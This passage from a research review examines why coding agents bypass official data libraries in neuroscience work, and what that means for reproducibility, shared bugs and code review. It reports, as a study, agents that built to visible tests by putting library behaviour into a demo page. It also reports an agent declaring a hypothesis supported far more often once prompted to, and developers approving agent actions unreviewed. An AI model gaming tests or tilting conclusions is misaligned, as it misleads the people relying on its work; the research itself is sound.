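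Luna's behaviour under the mildest prompt also suggests that a model often doesn't look anything up when it can write the code from memory. Luna skipped the library's files in 85% of the attempts that involved Beautiful Soup and 76% of those that involved pandas. A model can probably also use h5py and NumPy from memory to process an NWB file, but it may need to do some reading before using PyNWB. This is an inference, because Luna's problems didn't include a choice between a general and a specialised reader for the same file.

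The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the libraries that agents designed for LibraryDesignBench, which no model could have seen in training because they didn't exist yet. Agents wrote slightly simpler programs with the libraries designed by Claude Opus 5.5 than with production libraries such as pandas. Most of the new libraries copied the main ideas of the production libraries, which made them less unfamiliar. Still, agents can work with a library they have never seen if they have its documentation and a firm instruction to use it. Unfamiliarity may therefore affect an agent's choice of tools more than its ability to use them.

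Agents can also make mistakes when they use an unfamiliar library. In 188 of the 810 audited programs (23%), tests failed mainly because the agent found the right function but missed a fact it needed to use it correctly, such as a default or a required setting. Outdated knowledge would cause similar problems, because a call that worked in an old version may fail in the current one. After a few such failures, an agent has a good reason to go back to a tool it knows.

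The harness might also encourage agents to use general tools. An agent with a command line can do almost anything by writing a script, so it may not use specialised tools. Ma and colleagues ran each model in two harnesses, one that accepts only shell commands and another, OpenCode, that also has tools for reading, searching and editing files. Reuse of repository functions differed by at most 7 points between harnesses for the same model, but by as much as 25 points between models in the same harness. The choice of harness thus mattered less than the model. However, OpenCode's file tools handle text, so the comparison can't show whether agents would use a ready-made tool for loading recordings if the harness had one.

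### Learning the library takes more work

An agent can get one neuron's spikes with two lines of h5py. To get them through PyNWB, an agent that doesn't remember the library has to read a tutorial, find out which object holds the spikes, and learn how to retrieve them. If agents bypass libraries to save work, runs that use a library should take longer, and agents should bypass complicated interfaces more often than simple ones.

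Working with production libraries cost more in LibraryDesignBench, which fits the first prediction. Luna's cost also rose by about 80% from the mildest prompt to the strictest.

Zhang and Branson's records of their runs are less clear. They ran Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 with the prompt that required official libraries and with a nearly identical one that didn't. Each model worked in its maker's harness and in a third harness, Terminus. The table gives medians per run. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

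| | Steps, library required | Steps, not required | Tokens, library required | Tokens, not required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 130 | 200 | 21 million | 19 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 | 120 | 160 | 13 million | 15 million |
| Terminus, Opus 5 | 120 | 110 | 18 million | 14 million |
| Terminus, GPT-5.6 | 74 | 68 | 5.6 million | 4.5 million |

Claude Code and Codex took fewer steps with the libraries, while both models run in Terminus took slightly more. The comparison is rough because the runs that required the libraries covered four datasets, the others covered eight, and some datasets are harder to process. The supplied documentation may also have saved some searching. Even so, the table doesn't suggest that official libraries consistently added steps.

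It is also doubtful that agents try to save steps. RepoReuse's shell-only harness allowed 120 commands per turn, and Ma and colleagues had to add a running count of the commands used because agents tended to use all of them exploring and submit nothing. An agent trying to save steps would not have needed the count.

The effort an approach takes could still influence agents that don't calculate it. If a model's training favoured short successful runs, the model could have learned to write a loader straight away. Also, once an agent has opened a file with h5py to inspect it, it has already written much of the code for loading the data, and switching to PyNWB means starting again.

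Agents may also write their own code to reduce running time. The neuroscience prompt told them to avoid unnecessary file access and to speed up any conversion they expected to take more than 15 minutes. Reading one long list of spikes in a single operation may well be faster than using a library to read each neuron's spikes in turn. If agents found the library slow in a trial run, the prompt gave them a reason to replace it.

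### Tests reward the result, whichever code produced it

Developers often train models to program by rewarding code that passes tests. If a test checks only the output, calling a library and correctly rewriting it earn the same reward. This training doesn't particularly favor using the library, and the model may learn to treat passing the tests as the whole job. If so, agents would neglect a library most when they are given tests that don't depend on it.

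In *Building to the Test*, Microsoft researchers Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive web table in a different programming framework, as a library that other developers could reuse. They used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had 222 tests of how the table should behave, and they varied whether the agents could run them. The tests ran on a small demonstration page, because a table has to be on a page before anyone can click on it. An agent could make the page use the library, as the task intended, or write the table's behaviour directly into the page.

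In six of the 18 runs, the agent had no access to the tests. All six produced real but unfinished libraries, which later passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the other 12 runs, the agent could run the tests and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code. The agent used the tests in 11 of these runs, and each of the 11 passed at least 221. But in seven of those 11, the demonstration page did some of the library's work itself. In each of the seven, at least one of four main functions, such as sorting or resizing columns, was either missing from the library or present but unused.

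To confirm this, the researchers disabled parts of the libraries and reran the tests. In one run, all 29 resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled, so the page had been using its own copy. In another run, where the page depended on the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 tests fail. One agent had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and delivered no library.

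The instructions in every run required reusable parts, and in half of the runs with tests they also included a warning not to treat the tests as the goal. GPT-5.5 neglected the library in five of its six runs with access to the tests. In the sixth, it never ran the tests and produced a proper library that passed 161 of them. Opus 4.7 neglected the library in two of six runs, both without the warning.

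This is good evidence that access to tests can lead an agent not to use a library, although it comes from 18 runs of one task. It is much weaker evidence about training, because the experiment changed only what the agents could do during a run. Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz leave open whether training causes the behaviour. The agents were also building a library themselves, which is a different task from choosing whether to use PyNWB.

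The neuroscience agents worked with a similar test. They had to run a supplied program that trains a decoder, a model that predicts the animal's behaviour from its brain activity, and check that the decoder's predictions were better than chance. The program reads only the converted dataset, so it gives the same result whether the agent read the original data with PyNWB or h5py.

A test of output can indirectly reward use of the library if the library prevents errors that would lower the score, but such a test misses some of the errors that matter most. In the International Brain Laboratory's data, all three Claude Code runs confused left and right when labelling the mouse's choices. A decoder learns consistently swapped labels as easily as correct ones, so the mistake alone would not lower its accuracy. An agent that relied on that accuracy would have had no reason to check the official library.

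### Opening the file shows what is in it

Before writing a conversion script, an agent has to find out what the dataset contains. An h5py listing covers the whole file, while a library may show only the parts its developers chose to expose. If this is why agents read files directly, we would expect them to do so mainly at the start of a run, and to be more likely to use the library once they have a complete listing of the contents.

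None of the benchmarks tests this directly, but Luna works with programming libraries in a similar way. Under the mildest prompt, it searched the library's files before writing any code in 44% of attempts, and read the documentation or examples first in only 13%. Agents in general often alternated between searching a library and reading its source code, which suggests they readily learn how something works by inspecting its internals.

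This is a weaker explanation for why agents bypass PyNWB, because PyNWB can also display a file's contents, along with written descriptions. It may fit consortium libraries better, since these put more software between the user and the files.

An agent can also see everything in a file without knowing what the data mean. One of the benchmark's MATLAB datasets has a field called `R`, which marks the trials where the mouse was supposed to lick right. Zhang and Branson found that in four of six runs, the agent took it to mean that the mouse did lick right.

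The layout of the files can also mislead agents. In the Allen Institute's data, a microscope could record up to eight layers of the brain at once, and each layer has its own NWB file. All six runs treated each file as a separate session, although the agents' notes mentioned that files and sessions differ. Agents may well tend to look at the files first, but they still need documentation or working code to interpret them.

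### The library gets in the way

Some libraries require a login, a server connection, or a particular folder structure for the data. Others conflict with software already on the machine or have functions too rigid for the task. An agent can often avoid these obstacles by opening the file directly. If these obstacles cause the bypass, failed or awkward attempts to use the library should come before it, and agents should bypass the most troublesome libraries most often.

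The consortium libraries in the neuroscience benchmark are plausible examples. Zhang and Branson warn that such interfaces can be a barrier and that outsiders need effort to learn them. For the Allen data, the stricter prompt required `VisualBehaviorOphysProjectCache`, a part of the AllenSDK that manages downloaded files. But the benchmark had already downloaded the data, so an agent might reasonably skip setting up software that mainly fetches it.

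The benchmark can't show how much logins, network access or version conflicts matter in ordinary use, because it removed several of these obstacles by having the libraries and data already on the machine. Nearly all agents managed to use the libraries when they had to, so they could overcome whatever obstacles remained. Those obstacles could still have made h5py the easier choice.

The evidence is better that agents write their own code because the provided functions are awkward to use. In the audit of 810 programs, the most common reason for extra code was a function whose behavior the agent could not change, which accounted for 215 cases. In another 162 cases, the library had the necessary pieces but the agent had to connect them.

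Orlanski and colleagues also tested the effect of library design. GPT-6 Astra designed all the libraries twice, the second time with guidance on what suits coding agents, such as single calls that do a whole task and examples that run. The agents that wrote programs with the libraries had the same instructions both times, and their average score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. Firmer instructions seem to have helped more. The change from the mildest to the strictest prompt raised Luna's score with production libraries from 37.0 to 45.5.

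### How to isolate the cause

None of these studies isolates why agents bypass provided APIs in data work. The experiment that required official libraries comes closest, but it added the instruction and the documentation together, and it also used newer models and a revised prompt. Zhang and Branson reported the bypassing for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas the agents that complied ran on Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. The newer models might have used the libraries more often even without being told to.

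On current evidence, the most likely explanation is habit. Agents start with general tools they know well, these tools open the file, and neither the prompt nor the tests give them a reason to switch. This would explain the near-total compliance, the overuse of NumPy and the functions that agents read but don't call. It is less certain how much the effort of learning a library contributes, and almost nothing is known about the role of obstacles such as logins.

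Zhang and Branson released the records of what their agents did, so researchers could check what happened in each run before the agent bypassed a library and wrote its own loader. If the agent never looked for the library, habit or ignorance is the likely cause. If it tried the library and got an error, the error is the more likely cause. If it read the documentation and then chose h5py, it may have judged the library too much work. Orlanski and colleagues used a program to sort Luna's commands in a similar way, and the program's labels matched a person's in 59 of 60 spot checks.

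Records can show the order of events, but finding out what would have happened under other conditions requires an experiment. Researchers would give the same model the same dataset many times. In the baseline runs, the library would be installed but not mentioned in the prompt. Each further group of runs would change one condition.

| Change | Cause it tests | Result that would support the cause |
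|---|---|---|
| Ask for the library in one sentence, without adding documentation | Nobody asked | Less bypass |
| Put the documentation in the working folder, without comment | The agent doesn't find the function | Less bypass |
| Add the documentation, but rename the library and its functions throughout | The model knows general tools better | More bypass than with the documentation alone |
| Add one function that loads a whole session in the required form | Learning the library takes more work | Less bypass |
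| Take away the supplied test program | Tests reward only the result | Less bypass |
| Supply a full listing of each file's contents | The agent wants to see what is there | Less bypass |
| Make the library ask for a login | The library gets in the way | More bypass |

Renaming the library makes the model's memory of it useless without changing its functions. The researchers could also rename h5py. If agents choose h5py because they know it well, they should then use the official library more often.

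Such an experiment would need many more runs than existing experiments have had. Suppose agents bypass the library in 60% of the baseline runs, and a change reduces this to 40%. Researchers would need about 97 runs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing seven changes against the baseline would therefore take nearly 800 runs. Zhang and Branson's experiment with required libraries had 48 runs, divided among four combinations of model and harness. A shorter task would make 800 runs practical. Agents could load a single session and report a few values from it, instead of converting a whole dataset and training a decoder.

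The researchers would also have to count exploration separately from the finished script. An agent that lists a file's contents with h5py but then loads the data through PyNWB should count as using the official library. Repeating the experiment with a consortium library such as the AllenSDK would show whether agents bypass it for different reasons. They might bypass PyNWB out of habit, and the AllenSDK because it is hard to set up.

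## Reproducibility and agreement with community standards

In Zhang and Branson's benchmark, requiring agents to use official libraries did not measurably improve their results. But other people also need to reproduce scientific results and compare them with their own, and code that only one agent has used could make that harder.

People mean different things when they call a result reproducible. A result has *computational reproducibility* if a colleague runs the same script on the same data and gets the same numbers. In a *fresh analysis*, a colleague starts from the same data and question but writes new code without using the original script. A result is *robust* if it still holds after changes to decisions that a competent analyst could have made differently, such as which neurons to leave out.

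Reading an NWB file with an agent's own h5py loader instead of PyNWB doesn't harm computational reproducibility, as long as someone keeps the script. But fresh analyses could disagree, because the next agent will write another loader and may make different choices in it. Bypassing the API doesn't change how robust a finding is, but it can make robustness harder to judge, because two laboratories that get different answers from entirely separate code first have to work out which of many differences is responsible.

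### Rerunning a saved script

Once code exists, anyone can read, test and run it, whoever wrote it. In *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI*, Barba (2026) uses this point to answer the objection that language models are unpredictable. The same prompt may produce different code next month, and companies replace their models, so nobody can exactly repeat the process that generated a script. Barba argues that scientists have only ever asked to inspect the lasting record. A *characterization test* can help protect that record by storing what a trusted function returns now and failing if a later version returns something else. For a loader, the test might store the number of spikes from one neuron in one session. The same test would work whether the loader uses PyNWB or two lines of h5py.

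A hand-written loader can be more stable than the provided library. If the library's maintainers change a default, a script that calls the library may return different numbers after an update, while the agent's own code stays the same. Recording the library's version number solves this problem. The agent's script needs the same precaution because it still depends on h5py and NumPy.

Agents do not reliably record what their code needs. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025) examined 300 projects written by coding agents, and only 68.3% ran with the packages the agents had specified. Faulty code was a bigger problem than missing packages. The projects that ran loaded on average 13.5 times as many packages as the agents had declared, because packages bring in others. The neuroscience agents did better at writing working code, since every run in the main experiment produced a working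 conversion and a trained decoder. But they worked on machines the researchers had set up, and the scripts might not run as smoothly elsewhere.

Researchers who build AI systems to do science usually publish the code but often leave out the record of how it ran. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 such systems and found that 83% came with code but only 38% with random seeds or execution traces. A seed is a number that lets a program make the same "random" choices each time it runs, and a trace is a log of what the system did. A reader with only the final script can repeat the calculation but can't tell whether the agent tried the official library and got an error, or wrote three data loaders and kept the one with the most attractive result.

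### Running the agent again

To see how much results vary between runs, Zhang and Branson had each agent process each of their eight datasets three times, with the same prompt and files. Human evaluators then graded every step as incorrect, concerning, ok, match (the same as the experts' reference solution) or better. For each agent, they could compare 206 steps across the three runs. The best and worst runs were at least one grade apart in over 20% of these steps. They were three grades apart, the distance from "match" to "incorrect", in about 5%, or roughly ten steps per agent.

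Some of the one-grade differences may come from the grading, since the two evaluators disagreed about whether a decision was acceptable at all in about one case in ten. Inconsistent grading is less likely to explain a three-grade difference, and the code shows how much these runs could differ.

The clearest case involves recordings from the visual cortex of 19 mice that ran through a virtual corridor. The agents had to decide which neurons to include. The original paper had selected neurons for particular analyses, but the new dataset was for general use, so the right choice was to keep them all and let later users select. The reference dataset has about 4.1 million neurons, added up over 89 sessions. All three Claude Code runs avoided filtering. All three Codex runs filtered heavily, each by a different rule:

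| Codex run | Neurons kept | Share of the reference's neurons | Accuracy in decoding what the mouse saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visual-area neurons that responded to the corridor and told stimuli apart | 7.4% | 41% |
| 2 | Visual-area neurons that distinguished rewarded from unrewarded stimuli, plus some that predicted reward | 8.7% | 45% |
| 3 | Selected neurons from two higher visual areas, with none from the primary visual cortex | 2.5% | 80% |

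The last column gives the accuracy of the decoder trained on each run's data, compared with 66% for the reference dataset. The third run, which discarded the brain's main visual area, had by far the most accurate decoder. It also did about twice as well as the reference at decoding the mouse's position. A scientist who ran Codex three times and kept the version with the most accurate decoder would have kept this run, which got the worst grade. Other differences between the runs may have contributed to its accuracy, and choosing neurons for how well they distinguish stimuli can inflate this kind of score.

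Each of these scripts should return the same neurons every time it runs. All three would therefore pass a test of computational reproducibility, although their outputs contain very different data.

This case doesn't show that bypassing a library causes the variation, because the dataset was not one of the four with an official library. The Allen Institute's brain recordings do have one, and the three Claude Code runs stored that neural activity at three different time resolutions. One kept the microscope's rate of about 11 or 31 measurements a second, another converted everything to 30 a second, and the third averaged the activity over 750 milliseconds, which removed most of the detail. A library makes new analyses more alike only in the steps that its functions cover. The files already held the measurements at the microscope's rate, so an agent that loaded them through the AllenSDK would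 probably still have had to choose a time resolution.

Those steps can still matter a lot. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) gave six language models the same dataset and question, and found that repeated attempts could end in different conclusions. It compares this with studies in which many teams of people analysed the same data, and many of the differences came from how the teams prepared and cleaned it. An official library that supplies cleaned data would remove some of those choices. The experiment covered only one task, and the models wrote their code in a single attempt without running it, so agents that can test and correct their work may vary less.

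### Rebuilding a published result

When an agent reanalyzes a published study, its results can be compared with the published ones, which makes it easier to measure what is lost when the agent doesn't have the original code. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex try to reproduce the 72 estimates in two tables from a 2014 study of immigration and support for social policy, with different amounts of information. An estimate counted as an exact match only if its size, test statistic and mark of statistical significance all agreed with the published ones.

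| What the agent had | Exact matches, Claude Code | Exact matches, Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The data and a description of the methods | under 1% | 1.1% |
| The exact statistical model and the published results | under 1% | 39.4% |
| The original code as well | 100% | 100% |

The agents were much better at reaching the same conclusion. Given only the methods, Claude Code got the direction and significance of an estimate right 68.6% of the time, and Codex did so 77.8% of the time. Both exceeded 91% when also given the model.

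Much of the gap came from decisions about data preparation that neither the paper nor its supplement mentioned. In one of the surveys, an income of 999,996 meant that the person had not answered, so an analyst who misses this gives some respondents a very large income. The original authors had also made undocumented choices about people outside the labour force, education categories, and which country to use as a baseline. Different runs made these choices differently, and the number of respondents in an analysis could shift by about a thousand. The authors' script for Stata, a statistics program, specified how to handle all of these.

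Codex's 39.4% is an average of five very uneven runs. Two matched at least 95.8% of the estimates, while others matched almost none. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues think that some runs recovered Stata's original routine and rounding, while others wrote an internally consistent Python version that gave slightly different numbers. They did not test this explanation separately, but if they are right, replacing a field's usual software with new code can prevent an exact match even when the method is sound.

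Replacing standard software accounted for only a small share of one agent's failures to reproduce medical research. Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery*, built a benchmark called SEER-Repro from 20 published papers that use a large US cancer registry. Their agent wrote its own code and reproduced 77.4% of 2,190 claims. It failed on 420. The researchers attributed 28 of these failures to the agent approximating software it didn't have, such as Joinpoint, the National Cancer Institute's program for finding the years in which a trend changed. They attributed 251 to problems with the data, mostly that the data were no longer available.

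Those 28 cases amount to 6.7% of the failures and 1.3% of all claims. They were not bypasses as defined here, because the agent could not have run the standard program. The count also excludes approximations that worked, since the benchmark accepted any number within 5% of the published one, even if it came from a home-made substitute for Joinpoint. That tolerance is reasonable for checking a claim about cancer rates, but it would be too loose for a laboratory that wants to combine its own estimates with others made in Joinpoint, because small differences in method could be mistaken for differences between populations.

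### Whether agents make analyses more alike

If all agents tended to process data in the same way, their analyses would agree even without a shared library, and bypass would be less of a worry. Seventy-three teams of social scientists had earlier analysed the same data to study whether immigration reduces support for social policy. To test whether agents agree, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues also ran Claude Code and Codex 20 times each on that question and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams.

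They described every statistical model by 174 possible decisions, such as including a certain country or using a certain measure of immigration. The similarity of two models is

similarity = decisions found in both models / decisions found in either model.

If two models each include ten decisions and share six, they contain 14 different decisions in total, so their similarity is 6/14, or 0.43. The median similarity was about 0.45 for two models by human teams, about the same for two by Claude Code, and 0.70 for two by Codex.

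So agents don't generally make analyses more alike, although Codex's analyses resembled one another more than the human teams' did. That consistency doesn't mean Codex followed a community standard. When the researchers compared Codex's models with those of the human teams, the median similarity was again 0.45, and no agent model was identical to a human one. Claude Code usually included both the number of immigrants and the number arriving in its main model, which none of the human teams in the sample did.

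The estimates agreed more closely than the methods did. For people and for both agents, most models showed no statistically clear effect in either direction, so in this case the variety of methods did little to change the overall conclusion.

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents tested a fixed hypothesis on each of three datasets, and independent runs often disagreed about whether the data supported it. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes the variation in results in that line of research as comparable to that among human teams, and notes that the choice of model and the role assigned in the prompt could change the results even when the analysis was methodologically sound.

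Liu and colleagues found their medical results much more robust. They changed one analytical choice at a time in the 579 findings that their agent had fully reproduced, and flagged 55 (9.5%) where a change seemed to matter a great deal. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged findings and decided that in nine, no defensible alternative had overturned anything important. The tenth needed more work. But two agents starting from scratch would make many different choices at once, so this test probably understates how much their answers could differ.

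Prompt wording can also change an agent's conclusion when its estimates barely change. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues told the agents to look for defensible approaches and select the results closest to the hypothesis. Claude Code's estimates hardly moved, but the share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. For Codex, that share rose only from 15% to 25%. An official library for loading the data would have made no difference, because the change came after the estimates were finished.

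### The case for shared software

The psychologist Todd Gureckis thinks scientists should resist the temptation to have agents write everything from scratch. In *You can build it, but should you?* (November 2026), he describes agents that rebuilt whole packages in another programming language to redraw a single graph, and students who ask an agent for a web page that runs their experiment instead of using an established framework such as jsPsych.

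Web experiments can go wrong in ways their designers never think of. Participants press the back button, reload the page mid-trial, or lose their connection. Some faults appear only after thousands of sessions. A framework that many laboratories have used contains fixes for these problems that a new program lacks. If each laboratory has its own program, running a similar study at another laboratory won't reveal a mistake in how the first one saved its data. A reviewer also has to read unfamiliar code from the first line to find out how the data were produced.

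Gureckis argues that fixing a fault once for everybody would take less work than fixing it separately in every program, even if agents do all this reviewing in a few years, as they may. Nobody asks an agent to write a new operating system for each study, and the same reasoning applies to the layers above it. Gureckis does not object to throwaway code for a demonstration. Agents also make it easier to turn a private fix into a proper contribution to a shared tool, which many researchers used to find too much trouble.

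The argument applies well to data libraries, where the equivalent of the back button is a recording with a missing stretch or a session that the consortium later withdrew. It is weaker for a small official library with few users, because the benefit comes from thousands of user sessions rather than from official status.

Self-written code has fewer dependencies that can break, which is one reason to prefer it. In Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, agents received the original data and code of 54 published papers and had to reproduce the published results. Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks. Typical causes were missing packages, version conflicts, functions that a newer release had dropped, and file paths that existed only on the author's computer. A script that needs only h5py is less likely to fail because of package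 problems.

But Claude Code received the same files, repaired the broken setups by itself, and always produced an answer, and 93.4% of its answers were correct. As agents get better at such repairs, having few dependencies matters less, but finding mistakes in unfamiliar code still takes work.

### Twenty laboratories and one bug

A more serious reply is that laboratories that share a library also share its bugs. Suppose 20 laboratories process similar data, and any code they use has a 10% chance of containing a serious bug. If each uses its own code, the expected number of wrong results is 20 × 0.1 = 2. If all use one library, the expected number is still two, but there is a 10% chance that all 20 results are wrong and a 90% chance that none are.

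Now suppose that each laboratory has a 5% chance of noticing a bug in the code it uses. A bug in one laboratory's private code has only that laboratory to notice it. A bug in the library has 20, so the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

If whoever notices a bug fixes it and every affected laboratory reruns its analysis, the two arrangements come out like this:

| | Separate code | Shared library |
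|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong results at first | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that all 20 results are right at first | 12% | 90% |
| Chance that someone notices a given bug | 5% | 64% |
| Expected number of wrong results after repairs | 1.9 | 0.7 |

On these assumptions the library is clearly better in the long run. But until somebody notices the bug, the bug spoils all 20 results, and comparing them doesn't reveal it because they all agree. With separate code, a laboratory that gets an odd answer can see that 17 or 18 others got a different one.

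The 64% also depends on the number of users and how much their checks differ. With three laboratories instead of 20, the chance of discovery falls to 14%. If all 20 run the same routine checks, they may all miss the same thing, and the true chance could be close to 5%. The repair helps only if the laboratories hear about it and redo their work, which is a lot to ask after the papers are published.

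Brain imaging provides a real case of a shared fault. In 2016 Anders Eklund and colleagues reported that several common software packages found false effects too often, as Mueller, Lepsien and colleagues (2017) explain in a commentary on *Cluster failure*. Eklund's team analysed scans of people resting in the scanner as if they had been doing a task, so any response to the task had to be false. According to *Analysis of family‐wise error rates in statistical parametric mapping*, the standard tests worked properly when based on the strongest point of an effect. They failed only when based on the size of the active region, with a low threshold for counting a spot as active. The finding caused intense debate, and Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols (2018) answered their critics in *Cluster failure revisited*.

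A shared default can make such a weakness persist. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* looked at 388 studies and found that users of one package, FSL, mostly kept its preset threshold of p = 0.01. Several reports had strongly recommended 0.001, but only about 23% of the FSL studies used a threshold that strict.

Separate code would not necessarily have prevented this. The size-based tests relied on a mathematical approximation that was poor at low thresholds, so a laboratory that wrote its own code for the same formula would have got the same false effects. A test on data with a known answer exposed the fault.

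### Independent code as a check on the library

If an agent's loader and the official library give the same result, both are more likely to be right. If they differ, at least one has a fault or they follow different conventions. A bypass can therefore be useful if someone compares the results. If each program fails on one input in a thousand and their failures are independent, both fail together on one in a million, so agreement is excellent evidence. Agreement is much weaker evidence if the programs tend to make the same mistakes.

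Engineers once hoped to build very reliable systems by having several teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version gave the right answer on more than 99% of a million random tests, and six never failed. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once. Knight and Leveson had suspected this would happen, because people tend to make mistakes at the same difficult places even when they work alone.

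Coding agents also tend to make the same mistakes as one another. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed an entry test. At least two of them failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For a long, thin triangle, that circle is much bigger than the smallest one that contains the points, so the program wrongly answers no. Programs written by different agents in different languages made this mistake.

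Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Much of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Nearly a third of the possible groups still failed on some inputs, because at least two of their three members were wrong on the same input.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues found a similar pattern in 224 shorter programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). Letting five programs vote raised the average share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain that independent failures would have brought. When one model had written all the programs, the gain was less than 30% of what independence would have brought. Using different models helped more than changing the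 programming language or the prompt.

The example of the 20 laboratories depends on separate code having separate bugs. This may not be true if all 20 ask the same agent to write their loaders. All three Claude Code runs on the International Brain Laboratory's recordings confused the mouse's left and right choices, and 20 laboratories using that agent might well have made the same mistake. They would then have the main disadvantage of a shared library, which is that one mistake can spoil everyone's results without causing any disagreement. A laboratory that found the mistake could not fix it for the others, because they would have no common code.

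An agent's loader is a better check on an official library than on another loader by the same agent, because other people wrote the library, often knowing how the recordings were made. But the value of the check also depends on what the agent read. The Codex runs took the left-right convention from the consortium's source code, so if that code had been wrong, their loaders would probably have repeated the error and the comparison would have shown perfect agreement.

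## How well people and AI reviewers can check hand-written processing

Comparing the output of an agent's loader with the official library's is a good way to find mistakes, but most people who receive an agent's script will only read it, or have a second AI agent read it, before deciding whether to trust it. If the agent has bypassed the library, the reviewer has more code to read and has to know more about the data to notice a mistake.

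### What there is to read

Suppose a script needs the voltages from a recording named `probe` in an NWB file. PyNWB can return them in one line:

```python
volts = nwb.acquisition["probe"].get_data_in_units()
```

An agent that uses h5py might write this instead:

```python
data = f["acquisition/probe/data"]
volts = data[()] * data.attrs["conversion"]
```

To check the PyNWB line, a reviewer confirms that `probe` is the right recording, that `get_data_in_units` converts the data to volts, and that the installed version of PyNWB has no known bug in that function. The reviewer can confirm the last two from the documentation and release notes, and doesn't need to look them up again when another script makes the same call.

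The h5py version needs closer reading, and it contains a mistake. PyNWB multiplies by the conversion factor and then adds an offset, but the agent left out the offset. In a file with an offset of zero, both versions return the same voltages, so a test on that file would pass. With any other offset, every voltage is wrong by that amount. Both h5py lines do what they appear to do, so a reviewer can find the mistake only by knowing that NWB files can have an offset and noticing that the code never adds one.

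A full conversion script involves many such choices. Zhang and Branson graded 206 steps across eight datasets, or about 26 per dataset. An official library handles only some of these steps, such as loading and units, so the reviewer has to check the others even if the agent used the library.

A review of hand-written code also goes out of date quickly. Developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) felt they had to review all of an agent's code again each time they asked for a fix, because the agent might have changed other parts. If a script loads its data through PyNWB, a reviewer can see at a glance whether the new version still makes the same calls.

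Hand-written processing is arguably easier to check in some cases. The h5py fragment shows every operation, while the arithmetic in `get_data_in_units` is in another file that few users will open. A scientist who has never used PyNWB may find the h5py lines easier to judge. Some libraries also hide decisions that affect the science, such as leaving out whole recordings, whereas in a hand-written loader those decisions are visible in the code.

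This argument is strongest for short loaders and for libraries with few users or poor documentation. It weakens as the code gets longer. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that people who programmed with an agent understood the resulting code better when it had fewer lines, and agents tend to write more lines than a task needs. Visible code also helps only if someone reads it, and even a careful reader can't tell from the code that an offset is missing.

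On either route, it is easy to check whether the agent used the official library. For the 48 runs that required one, Zhang and Branson wrote a program that searched each script for required and forbidden calls. An AI judge checked the same scripts without seeing the program's results and reached the same conclusion every time. In 47 runs, the script loaded the data through the required library. One of those scripts also contained a fallback that read the International Brain Laboratory's tables directly with pandas, which a reviewer who looked only at the imports could easily have missed. But this kind of check doesn't show whether the agent then kept the right trials or labelled them correctly.

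### What the official interface would have recorded

Data providers often put their checks, permissions and logs in the official interface. Suppose a consortium discovers that the clock was faulty in one recording session. Its library can warn anyone who loads that session, and its server log can show who has already requested it. An agent that opens a copy on a laboratory's shared disk gets no warning and adds nothing to the log, so the consortium doesn't know to contact that laboratory.

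The agent has done nothing improper, and the problem isn't visible in the finished script, which contains a working loader. A reviewer would have to know about the warning to realise that the agent never received it.

Using the interface can also make a failure obvious. In the one run of the 48 that produced no dataset, Codex opened the International Brain Laboratory's library in a mode that uses only local files, couldn't find the full table of trials, and stopped. Zhang and Branson counted this as an error in using the library, but it was clear that something had gone wrong. A loader that reads whatever table it finds can instead finish normally with some of the trials missing.

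Some protections work whether an agent uses the provided library or processes the files itself. Zhang and Branson made the raw data read-only, so a badly written loader could not have damaged the originals. They also logged every agent's commands. Such a log records a command like `python convert_data.py` but not the files the script then opens, which may number in the hundreds. To identify them, a supervisor has to read the script or make it print a list.

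Few people seem to keep even a log of the commands their agents run. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and only 20% said they log or audit what their agents do. Reading the finished code can't replace a log, because an agent can read a file or run a command without leaving any trace in the code.

Many harnesses ask the user before an agent does something risky, which gives people another chance to supervise it. But 64% of the developers Wu and colleagues studied often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or connected services. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved something without close review, compared with 67% of the others,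 a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents approved more without close review than those who didn't, even after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much each developer used agents.

Volunteers reported their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for other developers, let alone scientists. In the neuroscience benchmark, nobody approved anything because the researchers had switched off the permission prompts. A typical Claude Code run had around 180 steps, so approving each one would have been tedious.

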